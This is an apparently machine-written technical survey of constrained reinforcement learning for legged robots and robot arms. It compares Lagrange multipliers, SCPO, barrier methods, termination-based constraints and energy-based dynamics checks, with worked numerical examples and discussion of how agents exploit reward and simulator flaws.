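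Suppose a robot must walk at 0.5 m/s or faster and spends half its time on level ground, at 0.6 m/s, and half on slopes, at 0.4 m/s. Its average speed is exactly 0.5 m/s, so a single multiplier stops changing. With separate multipliers, the one for slopes rises and the one for level ground falls, so the robot uses more power on slopes and less on level ground.

In practice the floor applies to the discounted reward that the robot can expect from each state onward, not to its speed at each instant. This reward must be at least r̄/(1 − γ), which is 50 when r̄ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. The rule therefore prevents long pauses better than short ones. The simulated robot in the experiment chose an action 100 times a second. It could stand still for a tenth of a second and still comply by moving at 0.55 m/s from then on, because 0.99¹⁰ × 0.553/0.01 is about 50. After a pause of a full second, it would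 have to move at 1.37 m/s.

The robot was a simulated Minitaur, which has four legs with two motors each. It walked over rough ground with noisy sensors, delayed signals and random pushes. Its reward was forward speed, and its cost was electrical power in watts, plus a penalty whenever a leg hit the body. With a single multiplier, the robot alternated between moving too slowly and using too much power before it settled, the same kind of oscillation that Stooke and colleagues analysed. With a multiplier for each state, it stayed closer to 0.5 m/s at a slightly lower cost.

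Fixed penalty weights did poorly when the reward for speed had no ceiling. At a weight of 0.003 the robot stood still, while at 0.001 it averaged about 1.25 m/s and reached the end of the course early. Neither weight produced a moderate speed. The team then stopped rewarding speed above the target to give the fixed-weight agents a better chance. The table compares the best of the four fixed weights, 0.001 in nearly every case, with learned multipliers. Each result is an average over four trained agents.

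| Target speed (m/s) | Fixed weight of 0.001: error | Fixed weight of 0.001: cost (W) | Learned: error | Learned: cost (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.01 | 104 | +0.01 | 127 |
| 0.2 | −0.01 | 210 | +0.03 | 107 |
| 0.3 | +0.06 | 155 | +0.04 | 90 |
| 0.4 | +0.06 | 196 | +0.05 | 133 |
| 0.5 | +0.13 | 251 | +0.05 | 143 |

Compared with the fixed weight, learned multipliers cut power use by a third or more at every target speed except the lowest, where the fixed weight used less power but left the robot slightly too slow. The learned agents also used more power at 0.1 m/s than at 0.3 m/s, which suggests that results varied considerably between training runs. At a weight of 0.003, the robot saved power by standing still at every target speed. The minimum speed constraint rules this out.

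Bohez and colleagues also trained one policy for all speeds from 0 to 0.5 m/s, with the target speed as an extra input. It followed the targets well but used 361 W at 0.5 m/s, compared with 143 W for a policy trained only at that speed. When the team set the target to 0.6 m/s, beyond the training range, power use rose to 774 W and the robot fell short of the target. The policy controlled speed mainly by changing the length of the robot's stride, and longer strides made the legs collide.

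### A camera and a single tag

The team also trained a real robot arm with seven joints. The arm held a cube with printed tags on its faces and had to bring it to a target position. The cube had to remain visible 95% of the time to a camera placed behind several obstacles. An episode lasted 600 steps at 20 steps per second, so the cube could be hidden for 1.5 of the 30 seconds.

Training began with all the weight on visibility. After about 200 training steps, the arm met the visibility floor, and the weight shifted until about 80% was on reaching the target. The arm learned to follow the outline of an obstacle and to turn its wrist so that the cube faced the camera. This shows that the method works on physical hardware, but the obstacles never moved and the team did not report a comparison with other methods on this task.

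The arm's final position also shows how closely an agent can fit its behaviour to the detector used for a constraint. The system counted the cube as visible if the camera recognised at least one tag. In the team's example, the arm came to rest with the cube between two obstacles and a single tag in view. This was a good solution if the designers wanted only to keep track of the cube, but not if they wanted a clear view of it. The experiment did not separately measure how much of the cube was visible.

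### Tracking the worst cost so far

*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead enforces per-step limits by constraining the highest cost in an episode. If that cost is within the limit, the cost at every other step is too, so one constraint can replace a thousand constraints on individual steps. The difficulty is that reinforcement learning algorithms estimate sums rather than maximums.

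Their method, SCPO, turns it into one. The agent keeps a record M of the worst cost so far. At each step, the new cost function charges only the amount by which the current cost c exceeds that record:

D = max(c − M, 0)

| Step | Cost c | Worst cost before this step, M | Increment D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | none yet | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The increments add up to 7, the maximum. This works only without discounting, since at γ = 0.9 the same increments would add up to 6.16. The agent also needs M, its highest cost so far, as an extra input, because a cost of 5 adds 3 if M is 2 but nothing if M is 7.

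The rest of SCPO resembles CPO. Each update searches near the current policy for the best one whose expected worst cost, plus a safety margin for prediction error, stays within the limit. The team proves that an exact version of this update would stay within the limit every time. But their experiments set the limit to zero, and since an expected worst cost can't be negative, any positive margin makes the exact condition impossible to meet. The practical algorithm uses approximations and, if it finds no permitted update, takes steps that reduce the expected worst cost.

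Because this method tracks the maximum, a violation adds nothing to the total unless it exceeds the worst one so far in the episode. Costs of 7, 0, 0 and 0 have the same total increment as costs of 7, 7, 7 and 7. Zhao and colleagues treat the resulting long runs of zero increments as a problem for prediction and discard some of them so that the network learns from a balanced set. This improved both reward and cost in a test with a simulated drone. But an agent that has already hit a pillar still has no incentive under this cost function to stop pressing against it.

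### Results with a limit of zero

The team extended Safety Gym with new robots, including a drone, a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged walker. The robot had to reach a goal without entering hazards or touching pillars. For hazards, the cost was the depth of entry. For pillars, it was 1 at each step of contact. The table gives the average total cost per episode at the end of training in four of the 14 test settings:

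| Setting | TRPO | TRPO with a multiplier | CPO | SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 8 hazards | 0.187 | 0.167 | 0.133 | 0.033 |
| Walker, 8 hazards | 0.327 | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.055 |
| Drone, 8 hazards | 0.456 | 0.196 | 0.694 | 0.048 |
| Point, 8 pillars | 3.481 | 0.663 | 0.566 | 0.259 |

SCPO had the lowest average cost per step in all 14 settings and the lowest total in 12. A separate layer that corrects unsafe actions had a lower total in the other two, both with the drone. SCPO still had violations, averaging about one step of contact every four episodes with pillars. Each result is an average of only two runs. CPO did better than the ordinary multiplier with the ant and the walker but much worse with the drone, so the ranking from the original Safety Gym experiments doesn't hold everywhere.

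Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to limiting the maximum instead of the total. If costs are never negative, though, the two constraints permit the same policies at a limit of zero, because the sum and the maximum are each zero only when every cost is zero. SCPO's advantage must therefore come from how it learns. The team also found that strengthening the ordinary method's penalty reduced its costs considerably, but the agent then learned the task more slowly.

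SCPO's return was slightly lower than that of unconstrained TRPO, by about 1% with the ant, 3% with the walker and 7% with the pillars. The difference was small largely because of the reward, which is proportional to progress towards the goal, with an extra 1 on arrival. Apart from discounting, a direct path and a long detour give the same total reward, and the episode ends at the goal, so a robot that arrives early can't use the remaining time to collect more. In the original Safety Gym, where a robot can use spare time to reach further goals, cautious robots lost most of their return.

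The same trade-off took another form with a humanoid robot. SCPO gave it the lowest cost per step, but its total cost per episode was higher than under several other methods because it took longer routes around the hazards. SCPO would seem the safest method if judged only by cost per step, even though the robot's total exposure to hazards on each trip was greater than under some of the others.

### From the average to the tail

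SCPO limits the worst cost of an episode only on average over episodes. Suppose one robot has a worst cost of 1 in every episode, and another has 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 10 in the tenth. Both average 1, so a limit of 2 permits both. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, addressed this by adding the variance of the worst cost:

mean + k × variance ≤ w

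The variance is 0 for the first robot and 9 for the second. With k = 0.5, their scores are 1 and 5.5, so the limit of 2 now excludes the second robot.

The team proves that an episode's worst cost stays below the left-hand side with probability at least 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1), where ψ is the smallest variance that occurs. If ψ is 0.04 and k is 10, the guarantee is 80%. Raising it to 95% requires a k of about 22. The result holds for any distribution of costs, so it is usually pessimistic. It also weakens as the variance shrinks. At a variance of 0.0001, k = 10 guarantees only 1%, although such a robot would be very consistent. A designer therefore needs to know how variable the robot will be to calculate the guaranteed probability for a given k.

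Zhao and colleagues report that this method handles per-step limits much better than earlier ones on simulated locomotion tasks. Their aim was safety, and they tested compliance with known costs.

### Three robots and four limits

A limit "at every step" can be defined in several ways, some of which still permit the trade-offs it is supposed to remove. For example, three robots might perform a task like those in Safety Gym, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step. The first spends one episode in 40 entirely in a hazard. The second is unsafe on 25 separate steps in each episode, at random times. The third enters a hazard once per episode, at a random time, and stays for 25 steps.

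| Robot | Average total | Average cost at a typical step | Average worst cost | Longest run in any episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bad episode in 40 | 25 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 1,000 steps |
| 25 separate steps | 25 | 0.025 | 1 | 1 step |
| One stay of 25 steps | 25 | 0.025 | 1 | 25 steps |

All three robots meet a limit of 25 on the total cost. They also meet, or very nearly meet, a limit of 0.025 on the average cost at each step, because that average is taken over episodes. When each step costs either 0 or 1, the worst cost in an episode, averaged over episodes, is the probability that an episode contains any violation. A cap of 0.05 on that probability would permit only the first robot, which has by far the longest violation. A rule that every step must be safe with certainty excludes all three.

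### Exploits that remain and limits that robots can't meet

A strict per-step limit rules out exploits in which an agent makes up for bad steps with good ones. Many other exploits involve no bad steps at all. Each turn of the boat in the lagoon was an ordinary manoeuvre, so no reasonable per-step limit would have stopped it from circling. Such a limit also would not have stopped the arm from holding on to its brick, since stacking a brick requires holding it.

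Per-step limits also fail to control effects that build up over time. A robot with a torque ceiling can overheat its motors by running them just below that ceiling for a whole episode. Every step complies, so only a limit on the total would detect the problem. Some requirements can't be written as per-step limits at all. An agent that must divide its time between two sites can't be at both at once, so a rule that it must be at each site at every step has no solution.

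Limits on every step can be impossible to meet in more ordinary tasks too. Bohez and colleagues point out that a fixed reward floor may be infeasible while the cart swings its pole up, because the pole starts out hanging down and no action puts it upright at once. They suggest a floor that depends on the state. Momentum causes a similar problem for prohibitions. A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s every second needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 8 metres from a wall, its cost is still zero because it hasn't touched anything, but it can no longer avoid the collision. A rule against contact therefore also rules out certain combinations of speed and distance, which the agent has to discover, often by crashing.

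For this reason, Zhao and colleagues consider it impossible to guarantee strict per-step safety during training without prior knowledge of how the system moves. For safety-critical uses, they recommend a separate monitor that can restrict the controls, even when the SCPO policy is already trained. Such a monitor can directly enforce a limit on torque or speed, whatever the agent has learned, but someone still has to choose which quantity to limit and where to set the limit.

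## Legged robots with limits on joints, contacts and gait

The designer of a walking robot has many things to limit at once, such as a dozen motor torques, the force on each foot, the tilt of the body and the order in which the feet land. Most teams have included these in the reward as weighted terms. Several have since made them constraints instead, and they credit the change with less tuning, less strain on the hardware and more natural movement. Those benefits need separate evidence, since a robot can stay within every torque limit by not climbing the stairs at all.

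### How walking rewards grow

Legged robots are usually trained to move at whatever velocity an operator commands. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated four-legged robot with just two rewards, one for moving forward faster than 1 m/s and one for using little torque. The robot gamed these rewards in the broad sense. It moved fast enough, but its feet slid over the ground at 1.1 m/s, other parts of its body hit the ground or each other, and it didn't trot.

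The usual remedy is another reward term for each flaw. The earlier controllers that Kim and colleagues list used between 6 and 14 terms, and the team reports that tuning the weights often takes several months. To show why, they corrected the three flaws one at a time, once with penalties and once with constraints. The table shows some of the rounds:

| Training | Speed reward | Body contact | Slip (m/s) | Gait mismatch |
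|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and torque only | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Contact penalty, weight 100 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 2.10 | 0.50 |
| Contact penalty, weight 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.23 | 0.49 |
| Slip penalty added, weight 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Slip penalty cut to 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Gait penalty added, weight 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Three constraints instead | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.024 |

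The penalty terms interfered with each other. The slip penalty of 10,000 nearly stopped the sliding but also slowed the robot, and the gait penalty brought some of the sliding back. The penalties took nine rounds of training, while the constraints took three, one for each flaw. This is a single example from a team that favours constraints. The team also changed the penalty weights by factors of ten or a hundred, so an experienced engineer might have needed fewer rounds.

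Reward weights also transfer poorly between robots. Kim and colleagues took a reward with twelve terms, tuned for a robot called Raibo, and used it to train ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy. ANYmal C followed commands badly and held its joints far from the intended posture, because the posture term was too small compared with the others. With constraints and only three reward terms, the same transfer worked without retuning, apart from an automatic adjustment of the torque weight for the robot's mass.

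### Three rewards and eleven limits

Bohez and colleagues' simulated quadruped had to meet a single floor on its speed. Kim and colleagues kept three rewards, for following commands, using little torque and changing the motor targets smoothly, and imposed eleven constraints:

| Constraint | Limit for Raibo |
|---|---|
| Joint angle, joint speed and joint torque out of range (three constraints) | 0.025 each |
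| Contact by any part except the feet | 0.025 |
| Body too low, too high or too tilted | 0.025 |
| Feet out of step with a set gait | 0.25 |
| Average body movement in uncommanded directions | 0.35 |
| Average foot speed during contact | 0.2 m/s |
| Average foot clearance in mid-swing | at least 7 cm |
| Average height of the highest foot | at most 11 cm |
| Difference between left and right behaviour | 0.1 |

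The first four rows list six *probabilistic constraints*, which limit how often something happens. The other five rows list *average constraints* on a physical quantity or a measure of symmetry. Training treats both kinds as limits on a discounted total, so good steps can offset bad ones.

The limits are also looser than they look because the costs are averaged over joints and feet. Each of the robot's twelve joints adds 1/12 to the cost when it is out of range, so a limit of 0.025 allows one joint to be out of range 30% of the time. Each of the four feet adds ¼ to the gait cost when it is on the ground or in the air at the wrong time. A limit of 0.25 therefore allows one foot to be off schedule all the time, though Raibo's gait cost was 0.16 in practice.

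The team trained controllers for seven simulated robots, six with four legs and one with two, weighing from 11 to 135 kg. All seven stayed within their limits. The team changed only one reward weight between robots, the one for torque, but also adjusted the limits on height, foot movement and joint range to suit the robots' bodies.

### A barrier in place of a multiplier

Kim and colleagues avoided learned multipliers, which they considered sensitive to their settings and often unstable. They used a logarithmic barrier, which changes the objective to

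J(π) + Σ log(dₖ − Cₖ(π))/t

where dₖ is the limit on cost k and t sets the steepness of the barrier. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches its limit. Differentiating it gives the effective penalty weight on a cost C with limit d:

1/(t(d − C))

With t = 100, the value the team used, the weight is 0.01 when the cost is 1 below its limit and 1 when the cost is 0.01 below it. The weight depends only on how far the cost currently is below its limit, whereas a Lagrange multiplier depends on past violations.

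The barrier has no value when the cost exceeds the limit, and an untrained robot exceeds most of its limits. The team therefore gave each violated constraint a temporary limit slightly above the current cost:

temporary limit = max(d, C + αd), with α = 0.02

Suppose the limit d is 2.5, the robot's cost is 10, t = 100 and α = 0.02. The temporary limit is 10.05, which is αd = 0.05 above the current cost, so the effective penalty weight is 1/(100 × 0.05) = 0.2. If the cost falls to 5, the temporary limit falls to 5.05 and the weight is still 0.2. Leaving aside how the algorithm rescales its cost estimates, a robot that exceeds a limit starts each update with the same penalty weight, 1/(tαd), whereas a Lagrange multiplier would keep rising.

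Raising either t or α tenfold cuts that fixed penalty to a tenth, which explains why some limits remained broken when the team tried each change. Movement in uncommanded directions reached about 0.45, against a limit of 0.35. Lowering t to 10 strengthened the penalty, and the robot met its limits by wide margins but followed commands less well. The original settings worked for all seven robots without retuning, but the barrier enforces a limit less persistently than a multiplier does.

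### Cutting off future reward

Many walking simulations end an episode when the robot falls, so it loses all later reward. *CaT* ("Constraints as Terminations"; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) extended this to more than 60 constraints on Solo-12, a small four-legged robot. A violation ends future reward with probability δ, but the simulation continues so that the robot can learn to recover.

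In expectation, ending the reward with probability δ is the same as multiplying all rewards from that step onward by 1 − δ, the probability that the reward continues. The algorithm therefore multiplies the current reward by 1 − δ and replaces the discount factor γ with γ(1 − δ). It needs no Lagrange multipliers or separate networks to predict costs, and adding it to a standard algorithm takes a few lines of code.

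For each constraint, the probability is proportional to the size of the violation:

δᵢ = pᵢ × (current violation ÷ largest recent violation), up to a maximum of pᵢ

Each δᵢ is pᵢ times the current violation divided by the largest recent one, and the largest δᵢ becomes δ. For hard constraints, such as a ban on hitting the ground with a knee, pᵢ is 1. For soft ones, such as a torque limit, pᵢ rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. Dividing by the largest recent violation makes the rule stricter as the robot improves. With pᵢ at 0.25, an excess torque of 1 Nm gives δᵢ = 0.05 when the largest recent excess is 5 Nm, and 0.25 when the largest is 1 Nm.

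To compare this with a Lagrange penalty, suppose that a robot earns 1 per step at γ = 0.99, so its future is worth 100. A violation with δ = 0.1 then costs 10, the same as a penalty with λ = 10:

| Violations | Return with δ = 0.1 | Return with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| One, now | 90 | 90 |
| Two, now and at the next step | 81.1 | 80.1 |
| One at every step | 8.3 | −900 |

The penalty for a violation under termination is δ times the future reward. It scales with the rewards, so the designer doesn't have to rescale anything if every reward becomes ten times as large. A clumsy robot that earns only 0.2 per step has 20 in future reward and loses 2 for a violation, so it can still experiment. The penalty also shrinks as violations accumulate, because less future reward remains.

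But termination has no equivalent of the cost limit d. A formula and a schedule set δ, so the designer finds out how often violations occur only afterwards, as with a fixed penalty. A robot can also still violate constraints to get more reward. In the example, a gait that breaks a rule at every step is worthwhile if it gets more than about 12 times the reward of a gait that breaks none, and one that breaks a rule every tenth step needs only about twice the reward.

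Two details could create loopholes. First, δ is the largest of the individual probabilities, not their sum, so a robot that is already breaking one soft limit badly gets no extra penalty for breaking others by less. Second, negative rewards can make violations beneficial. If the robot expects a reward of −1 at every step, its expected future rewards total −100, and a violation with δ = 0.1 raises that to −90. Chane-Sane and colleagues therefore assume non-negative rewards, but the three rewards that Kim and colleagues used are all penalties, so they would need a constant added first.

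In simulation on flat ground, CaT earned an average reward of 683 and exceeded the 3 Nm torque limit in 0.5% of steps. A more complicated method with fixed penalties earned 593 and exceeded the limit in 8% of steps. When every constraint was hard, the robot learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot always violates some constraint and so never receives reward. *LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Milosevic and colleagues have since extended CaT to algorithms that reuse stored experience and tested it on simulated humanoids with muscles.

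### Fewer weights, more limits

Kim and colleagues tuned three reward weights instead of twelve, but they also had to choose eleven limits, the timing of the gait and the permitted range of each joint. Many of these are easier to choose than weights because they have physical units. A torque limit, for example, can come straight from the motor's specifications. Others took some trial and error. The team set the limits on foot speed and uncommanded movement after looking at training logs, and chose the two-legged robot's hip range by watching online videos of it.

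In *ECO* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues used a Lagrange multiplier to limit the energy use of BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 cm tall. They measured energy use at each step by summing the absolute values of torque times speed over the leg joints. At a walking speed of 0.1 m/s, the limit was 60 joules for a 24-second episode, or 2.5 watts on average. A second constraint required that if the robot's observations were mirrored from left to right, its actions would be too.

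The team compared the multiplier with fixed energy penalties at weights between 0.001 and 0.1. Low weights saved too little energy, high weights made the robot fall, and none gave a satisfactory balance. Averaged over ten training runs, the robot met the energy limit and seldom fell when trained with the multiplier. The team reports that the physical robot used about 2.3 times less energy than with ordinary reinforcement learning and about six times less than with a conventional planner.

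This is good evidence that a multiplier can find a balance that a coarse search over weights misses. But the method still required tuning. Huang and colleagues first trained a robot without the energy limit to measure its energy use, then searched for a suitable limit, which took around four hours, and they set higher limits for higher speeds. Twelve weighted reward terms also remained. When they tried turning more of these terms into constraints, as Kim and colleagues had done for four-legged robots, training became unstable. They suggest this is because a humanoid has far fewer ways of walking that satisfy many limits at once.

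Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, removed the reward altogether. Their robot, Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs, four of them with driven wheels, and had to stand up from a random pose. With the reward set to zero, the Lagrangian is just the sum of the constraints, each weighted by its multiplier:

L(π, λ) = λ₁G₁(π) + λ₂G₂(π) + …

Here Gᵢ is the margin by which the robot meets constraint i, and is negative when the robot violates it. The constraints covered the final pose, falling, contact between the body and the floor, fast leg swings and the final tilt. Five hand-written rewards all failed to bring the robot to the target pose, while two constraints, on pose and falling, succeeded. With all five constraints, the trained policy stood the physical robot up from each of 19 starting poses.

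The constraints were too strict for the robot ever to meet them all. For example, the limit on body contact was zero, but contact still occurred 0.6% of the time in simulation. The multipliers for pose, contact and leg swing kept growing, so in practice the robot was still maximising a weighted sum. If it had met every constraint, it would have had nothing more to gain, since there was no separate reward to maximise, and so perhaps no incentive for gaming.

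### Violations in simulation and on hardware

Kim and colleagues recorded about 25 minutes of sensor data while Raibo walked outdoors. Its costs for joint angle, speed and torque were 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002, all well below the limit of 0.025. The robot's sensors could not measure the other constraints directly. These results show that limits learned in simulation can hold on a real robot, but not how much the constraints helped, because there was no such recording for a robot trained with rewards alone.

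Kordos and colleagues provide a fuller comparison. They trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 to follow commands over rough ground, with a map of the terrain around it. Limits on torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, changes in action and body tilt worked by termination, as in CaT. A penalty on mechanical power discouraged wasted energy, and no term described the gait. They then removed or replaced one component at a time. In the table, terrain level is how far the robot advanced through increasingly difficult ground, energy cost is the work done divided by weight times distance, and violations are the share of steps over the limit for the worst joint and limit:

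| Training | Terrain level | Energy cost | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional weighted reward | 3.0 | 0.64 | 13.3% |
| Limits | 3.72 | 1.18 | 0.86% |
| Limits and gait constraints | 3.33 | 0.94 | 0.66% |
| Limits and energy penalty | 3.11 | 0.28 | 0.50% |
| Limits, energy penalty and gait constraints | 2.65 | 0.43 | 0.9% |
| Energy penalty, limits as fixed penalties | 3.01 | 0.34 | 1.9% |
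| Energy penalty, no limits | 2.5 | 1.53 | 53.4% |

Limits and an energy penalty cut violations by 96% compared with the conventional reward. But the robot with the conventional reward trained without those particular limits, so the result mostly shows that a robot complies better with limits it trained on. The version with fixed penalties is a closer comparison, and it broke the limits about four times as often as the version with terminations. However, the team tried only three penalty weights, with three runs each, and did not test learned multipliers.

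The robot trained with limits alone broke them in 0.86% of steps in simulation and 0.7% on a real flat floor, but in 14 to 16% on two real obstacle courses. A robot trained with an energy penalty as well stayed at about 1% on the same courses. Kordos and colleagues attribute the difference to the gait. Without the energy penalty, the robot bounded with all four feet off the ground about a quarter of the time, which left little room for timing errors. When they added a 20-millisecond delay in simulation, its velocity error rose from 0.17 to 0.47 m/s, while the other robot's rose only from 0.19 to 0.26 m/s.

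### When one limit makes another flaw worse

None of these teams set out to measure gaming, but some of their results bear on it. In the simplest experiment by Kim and colleagues, a limit on body contact ended the contact, and the robot's feet then slid at 1.44 m/s instead of 1.10. Ishihara and colleagues found a larger effect when they added constraints one by one:

| Constraints | Body contact | Fastest leg swing (rad/s) | Final sideways tilt |
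|---|---|---|---|
| Pose and falling | 0.5% | 3.0 | 3.9° |
| With body contact added | 0.1% | 8.9 | 6.9° |
| With leg swing added | 1.0% | 1.1 | 3.8° |
| With tilt added | 0.6% | 1.7 | 0.06° |

When the team added a constraint to keep the robot's body off the floor, the robot swung its legs nearly three times as fast. Limiting the swing brought the speed down, but body contact rose to twice its original level. Each figure is an average of only ten runs, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. The increase in leg speed is less likely to be, and it is what one would expect from an agent that sacrifices whatever the designer has not yet constrained. Adding constraints worked here because the engineers watched the robot after each change and could recognize a dangerous leg swing.

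The clearest exploit appeared when Kordos and colleagues removed the operational limits. The robot made progress over the terrain by exploiting inaccuracies in the simulator, and it exceeded the limits in more than half of all steps. Restoring the limits prevented this. The team had set them to protect the motors, not to block a particular exploit, so this is some evidence that ordinary hardware limits can block exploits nobody has listed. However, the team counted only how often the robot broke the limits, and training with limits naturally reduces that number.

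Success on a real obstacle course is closer to the true objective, because the robots never trained on it. Two robots trained under the same limits, one of them with an added energy penalty. In simulation, the robot without the penalty reached a higher terrain level, 3.72 against 3.11. The ranking reversed on a real course with two steps and a ramp, where that robot failed all five attempts and the one with the penalty succeeded in four. Five attempts per robot is a small sample, but the difference is large.

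Solo-12 showed another way to score well without doing the task. When commanded to walk up stairs sideways, the robot often stood still, and it succeeded in only 42.5% of attempts. Standing still forfeits the reward for following the command but avoids the violations that a difficult climb might cause. Chane-Sane and colleagues also tried adding a constraint that the robot stay within 0.2 m/s of the commanded velocity, which made standing still a violation too. Success on the sideways stairs doubled to 85%, while torque violations there rose from 0.3% to 1.8% of the time. The added constraint resembles the success constraint that Roy and colleagues gave their game character.

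A limit on total energy creates a similar incentive, because a robot that falls early uses less energy. Huang and colleagues tested a barrier method like the one Kim and colleagues used. At its stronger setting, the robot met the energy limit but its episodes were shorter. They attribute the shorter episodes to overly cautious behaviour, but some of the energy saving may have come from falling sooner. The robot with a learned multiplier completed nearly full episodes, so it did not save energy by falling early.

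### Whether to prescribe the gait

Kim and colleagues could make a robot trot or bound by changing the timing in the gait constraint. If an engineer wants a trot for its own sake, that constraint specifies the goal exactly. More often, engineers want a trot because they expect it to be steady and efficient. The constraint then requires the robot to use their solution to a problem it could have learned to solve, and that solution may be wrong in situations they didn't consider.

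Constraints on posture and gait can prevent a robot from doing its task, as Chane-Sane and colleagues found with the four-legged robot Solo-12. On flat ground, they required the body to stay level, each foot to spend about a quarter of a second in the air, and no more than two feet to touch the ground at once while walking. Their standard version switched these rules off on rough ground and averaged 79% success over four real obstacles. When they left the rules on everywhere, average success was 34%. Climbing onto a platform as high as the robot's body requires tilting, which the rules forbade.

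Kordos and colleagues tested whether the robot needs gait rules. Rules on air time and the number of feet in contact, applied everywhere, lowered the terrain level both with and without the energy penalty. They also kept the robot in a wasteful bounding gait at all three air-time settings tested. With the limits and the energy penalty but no gait rules, the robot learned to trot, which earlier studies had found to be the efficient gait at these speeds. It lifted its feet 2.3 cm on flat ground and 5.7 cm on uneven ground, whereas a fixed clearance rule would not have distinguished between the two. When the gait rules were switched off on rough ground, as Chane-Sane and colleagues had done, the robot still bounded and used about four times as much energy as the one without gait rules. Kordos and colleagues had to write this switch themselves because the published CaT code lacks it, and their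 robot differed from the one Chane-Sane and colleagues used.

The energy penalty worked better because it gives a reason to prefer one gait over another and leaves the choice to training. It is still a proxy with a hand-chosen weight. A larger weight saves more energy but makes the robot less likely to attempt difficult ground. Without the terrain map, the energy-saving robot kept one front leg stretched out ahead to feel for obstacles. The robot also trotted at every speed, although earlier work had found walking more economical at low speeds. Kordos and colleagues suggest this may be because the penalty counts power over time rather than energy per metre.

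BRUCE falls between these cases. The symmetry constraint rules out a limp without fixing when each foot lands, but the reward still includes terms for a set contact schedule, time in the air and foot clearance. The designers had therefore largely specified the walk, and the energy limit refined it with lighter steps and straighter knees.

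## Limits on what is physically plausible

Limits on torque, contact and gait depend on the simulator moving the robot correctly. When Kordos and colleagues removed the operational limits from their four-legged robot, it made progress by exploiting inaccuracies in the simulator, and such progress disappears on a real robot. A dynamics constraint addresses these errors more directly by limiting how the state may change from one step to the next.

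### Surfing on boxes and running away

Some exploits depend on an error in the simulated physics, while others would work equally well in a perfect simulator. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes, ramps and walls, and the agents found both kinds. At each step after a head start, the hiders earned 1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. Positions and velocities were continuous, but the agents chose their forces from a fixed set of levels.

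In early versions of the hide-and-seek environment, the floor had no edge. Dharna and colleagues recount that the hiders grabbed a wall and ran backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. This exploit did not depend on an error in the physics. The team stopped it by enclosing the play area and deducting 10 from the reward of agents that strayed too far outside it.

Surfing on boxes took much longer to appear. The hiders had learned to build shelters and to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area so that the seekers could not use them to climb in. After 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, grip the box from above and push themselves along to the shelter. The simulator allowed this even though they were off the ground. In reality, a person who stands on a box and holds it can't push it across the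 floor, because their feet push it back just as hard.

Baker and colleagues had expected the ramp defence to be the last new strategy, and OpenAI wrote that it had not known the environment supported some of the later ones. Hiders responded to surfing by locking every box before building, but teams of one or two often ran out of time. Surfing counts as gaming only in the broad sense that it departed from the strategies the designers had wanted, which were ones a person might use. Baker and colleagues observed surfing directly and recorded a slight rise in box movement when it appeared, but they did not report how often seekers did it.

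Moving a trained policy to a more accurate simulator or to real hardware can help separate exploits that depend on simulator flaws from those that are physically possible. A surfing seeker would lose its advantage there, while a hider that runs away with a wall would keep it.

### Predictions and energy budgets

One way to write a dynamics constraint is to limit the mismatch between the next state s′ and a trusted prediction f of what should follow from state s and action a:

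‖s′ − f(s, a)‖ ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest mismatch allowed. The prediction must come from a source that does not share the simulator's errors, such as a second simulator or recordings of a real robot. If the designer also used the hide-and-seek simulator for f, surfing would produce no mismatch.

A learned prediction also has errors. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent for the video game *Doom* inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting and made fireballs vanish as they formed, but these movements don't work in the real game. A learned f could be wrong in the same places as the simulator and miss an exploit. It could also be wrong about a movement that is new but possible, in which case a small ε would forbid that movement.

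The other approach limits the energy gained beyond the work done:

E(s′) − E(s) ≤ W

During each step, the robot's mechanical energy E, which comes from its height, its motion and any compressed springs, can rise by no more than W, the work done by its motors and other outside forces. Friction and impacts only remove energy, so the rule needs no lower bound. It doesn't require predicting where each limb will go, and it applies to movements nobody has seen before.

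Suppose a 10 kg robot starts at rest with no stored energy, and its motors supply 50 J. Raising it by 2 m takes

mgh = 10 × 9.81 × 2 ≈ 196 J

so it can't rise that far. The most that 50 J could lift it is 0.51 m. If the simulator shows it 2 m up, at least 146 J came from an error, perhaps a contact that threw the robot upward too hard. The designer doesn't need to know which error it was. If the robot rode up on a moving platform, however, the platform's work belongs in W too, and leaving it out would flag a legitimate climb.

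Simulators make small rounding errors, so in practice the rule needs a tolerance. A tolerance of 0.1 J per step permits 100 J of free energy over 1,000 steps, enough to lift this robot another metre. A limit on the episode's total would prevent this, but the designer still needs the per-step limit because energy lost in footfalls can hide free energy in the total. If the motors do 500 J of work on a flat walk and the footfalls absorb all of it, the total has 500 J to spare, and a free 146 J would go unnoticed.

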